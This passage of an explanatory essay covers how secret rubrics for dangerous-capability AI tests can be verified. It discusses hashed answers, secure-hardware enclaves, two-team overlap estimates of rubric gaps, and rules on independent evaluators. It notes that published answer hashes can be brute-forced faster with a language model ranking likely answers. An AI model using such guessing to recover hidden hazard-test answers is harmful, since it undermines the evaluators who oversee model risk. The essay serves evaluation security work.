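1. Experts write questions and hash their answers, with the question itself as the salt. They send both to an auditor.
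2. The auditor passes each expert the other experts' questions, without the hashes. The experts answer those they can and return hashes of their answers.
3. The auditor drops questions with too few answers, and questions on which the hashes don't match.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashed answers. Anyone can now hash a model's answer and see whether it matches.

The auditor can check that experts agree without learning the answer. But the method works only for short, exact answers, such as the standard name of a chemical, so it can't grade a protocol. On the yeast rubric, it would mark "37 °C" as correct and "37 degrees" as wrong.

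Publishing hashes is also unsafe when the answers can be guessed. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute to compute on one processor core. Trying a list of 10,000 chemical names would still take only about a week on one core, or under three hours on 64. A language model can shorten this further by putting the most likely answers first, and models have become much better since 2023. Bricman accepts that the method is meant to slow guessing, not prevent it. Once the hashes are public, though, nobody can withdraw them, and guessing will get faster as computers and models improve. Developers do not seem to have adopted the method for hazard tests, and for most dangerous questions a private test is probably safer.

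### Running the test in secure hardware

Outside testers want to keep their questions from developers, who in turn don't want to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars, which gives its owner a strong incentive to prevent leaks.

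Some processors can run a program inside an enclave, a sealed area with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner can't read. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which software is running. (Engineers call this an attestation as well, but it comes from a chip rather than a reviewer.) Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose using enclaves for AI tests:

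1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the code that scores them.
2. An enclave starts up and proves which software it contains.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only one overall result.
5. A public log records the result together with hashes of the model and the test, signed by the chip.

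Users can later ask for proof that the model answering them is the one that got the published score. This rules out a developer testing one model and releasing another, which nobody could detect by reading the rubric.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. It answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics processor's $0.12, and was about 110 times slower. At that speed, 960 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take six days and cost about $56. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times. Fitting the largest models inside an enclave is a harder problem.

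Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer or the cloud provider. Running the test on several companies' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one of the systems could then leak the rubric. For hazardous material, a single well-studied system is probably better.

An enclave could run an autograder with a secret rubric, so a tester could use another company's model as the grader without showing that company the material. This wouldn't work for human graders. Schnabl and colleagues list tests scored by a language model among the possible uses, but did not try one. Even with an autograder, the hardware would prove only that the model gave a certain score, not that experts would agree with it.

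Pilots have become more realistic. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial that OpenMined, a privacy software nonprofit, ran with staff from AISI and Anthropic. The trial used a set of biology questions hosted by AISI and an open model as a stand-in for Anthropic's own. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with Gemini, its closed model, in which the evaluator couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. The questions came from unpublished sets owned by MLCommons, an industry group, and Singapore's AI safety institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

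Developing enclave software is expensive. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation* lists a two-year grant of $10.9 million for OpenMined's work on enclaves. Once the software exists, each further test should be much cheaper, but the software won't reduce the cost of expert graders.

### Why a verified rubric can still be a bad one

Suppose the yeast rubric requires water at 60 to 70 °C, which kills the yeast, so the protocols with the highest scores don't inflate the balloon. Every check could still succeed. The developer could publish the hash in advance and never change the rubric, a second panel could follow it faithfully and give almost the same scores as the first, an enclave could add up the points correctly, and a reviewer could attest that all this happened.

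The checks miss the mistake because they all assume the rubric is correct. To test the rubric, a reviewer needs evidence that doesn't depend on it. For example, a second team of cleared experts could list the critical failures for the same task before seeing the developer's list.

Counting the overlap gives a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Suppose the developer lists 18 critical failures, the second team lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The developer found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80%. If it found 80% of all critical failures, there are about 18 / 0.8 = 22.5 in total, so its list is missing four or five. Three of those are on the second team's list, and perhaps one or two are on neither. The developer could publish these counts without naming any of the failures.

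The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all failures are equally easy to notice. If both teams miss the same failures, the developer's list will look more complete than it is, so the second team should come from a different organisation and preferably a different speciality. Having both teams score the same responses with their own rubrics would show whether the differences between the rubrics affect the scores.

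Someone can also carry out the highest-scoring protocols for a harmless twin of the dangerous task. If they work, the developer's way of writing rubrics is sound for at least one task, though the developer may still have made a mistake in the rubric for the dangerous one.

### What current rules and proposals would require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires more than most rules. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. Exceptions apply if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches properly and finds no suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter for weapons tests, since so few people qualify. Developers send the full model report to the EU's AI Office, but any published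 version can be a summary without the sensitive parts. The Code doesn't require a second panel or specify how to measure agreement between graders.

The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This could give those experts a legal way to examine a test, although they might not publish what they found.

US federal guidance is voluntary. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results for voluntary standards. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge doesn't settle what those evaluators may read or publish.

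California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. A similar rule for grading would be useful even if outsiders had no right to see the rubric, because developers would have to give a reason for each redaction.

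*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Evaluators inside a laboratory could watch the grading and see drafts of the rubric that an outside reviewer might never hear about.

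How much this would help with secret rubrics depends on details that are still undecided. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A law could require developers to keep every response and its original score, let the evaluator choose a random sample to regrade, and allow the evaluator to publish the average difference between the original and new scores without the developer's approval.

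The evaluators would also need to include people who can judge a biological protocol. METR's published reviews of Anthropic concern automated research and misalignment. SecureBio has the right expertise and already works with Anthropic as an evaluator, so it could fill this role, at least for tests it did not help develop.
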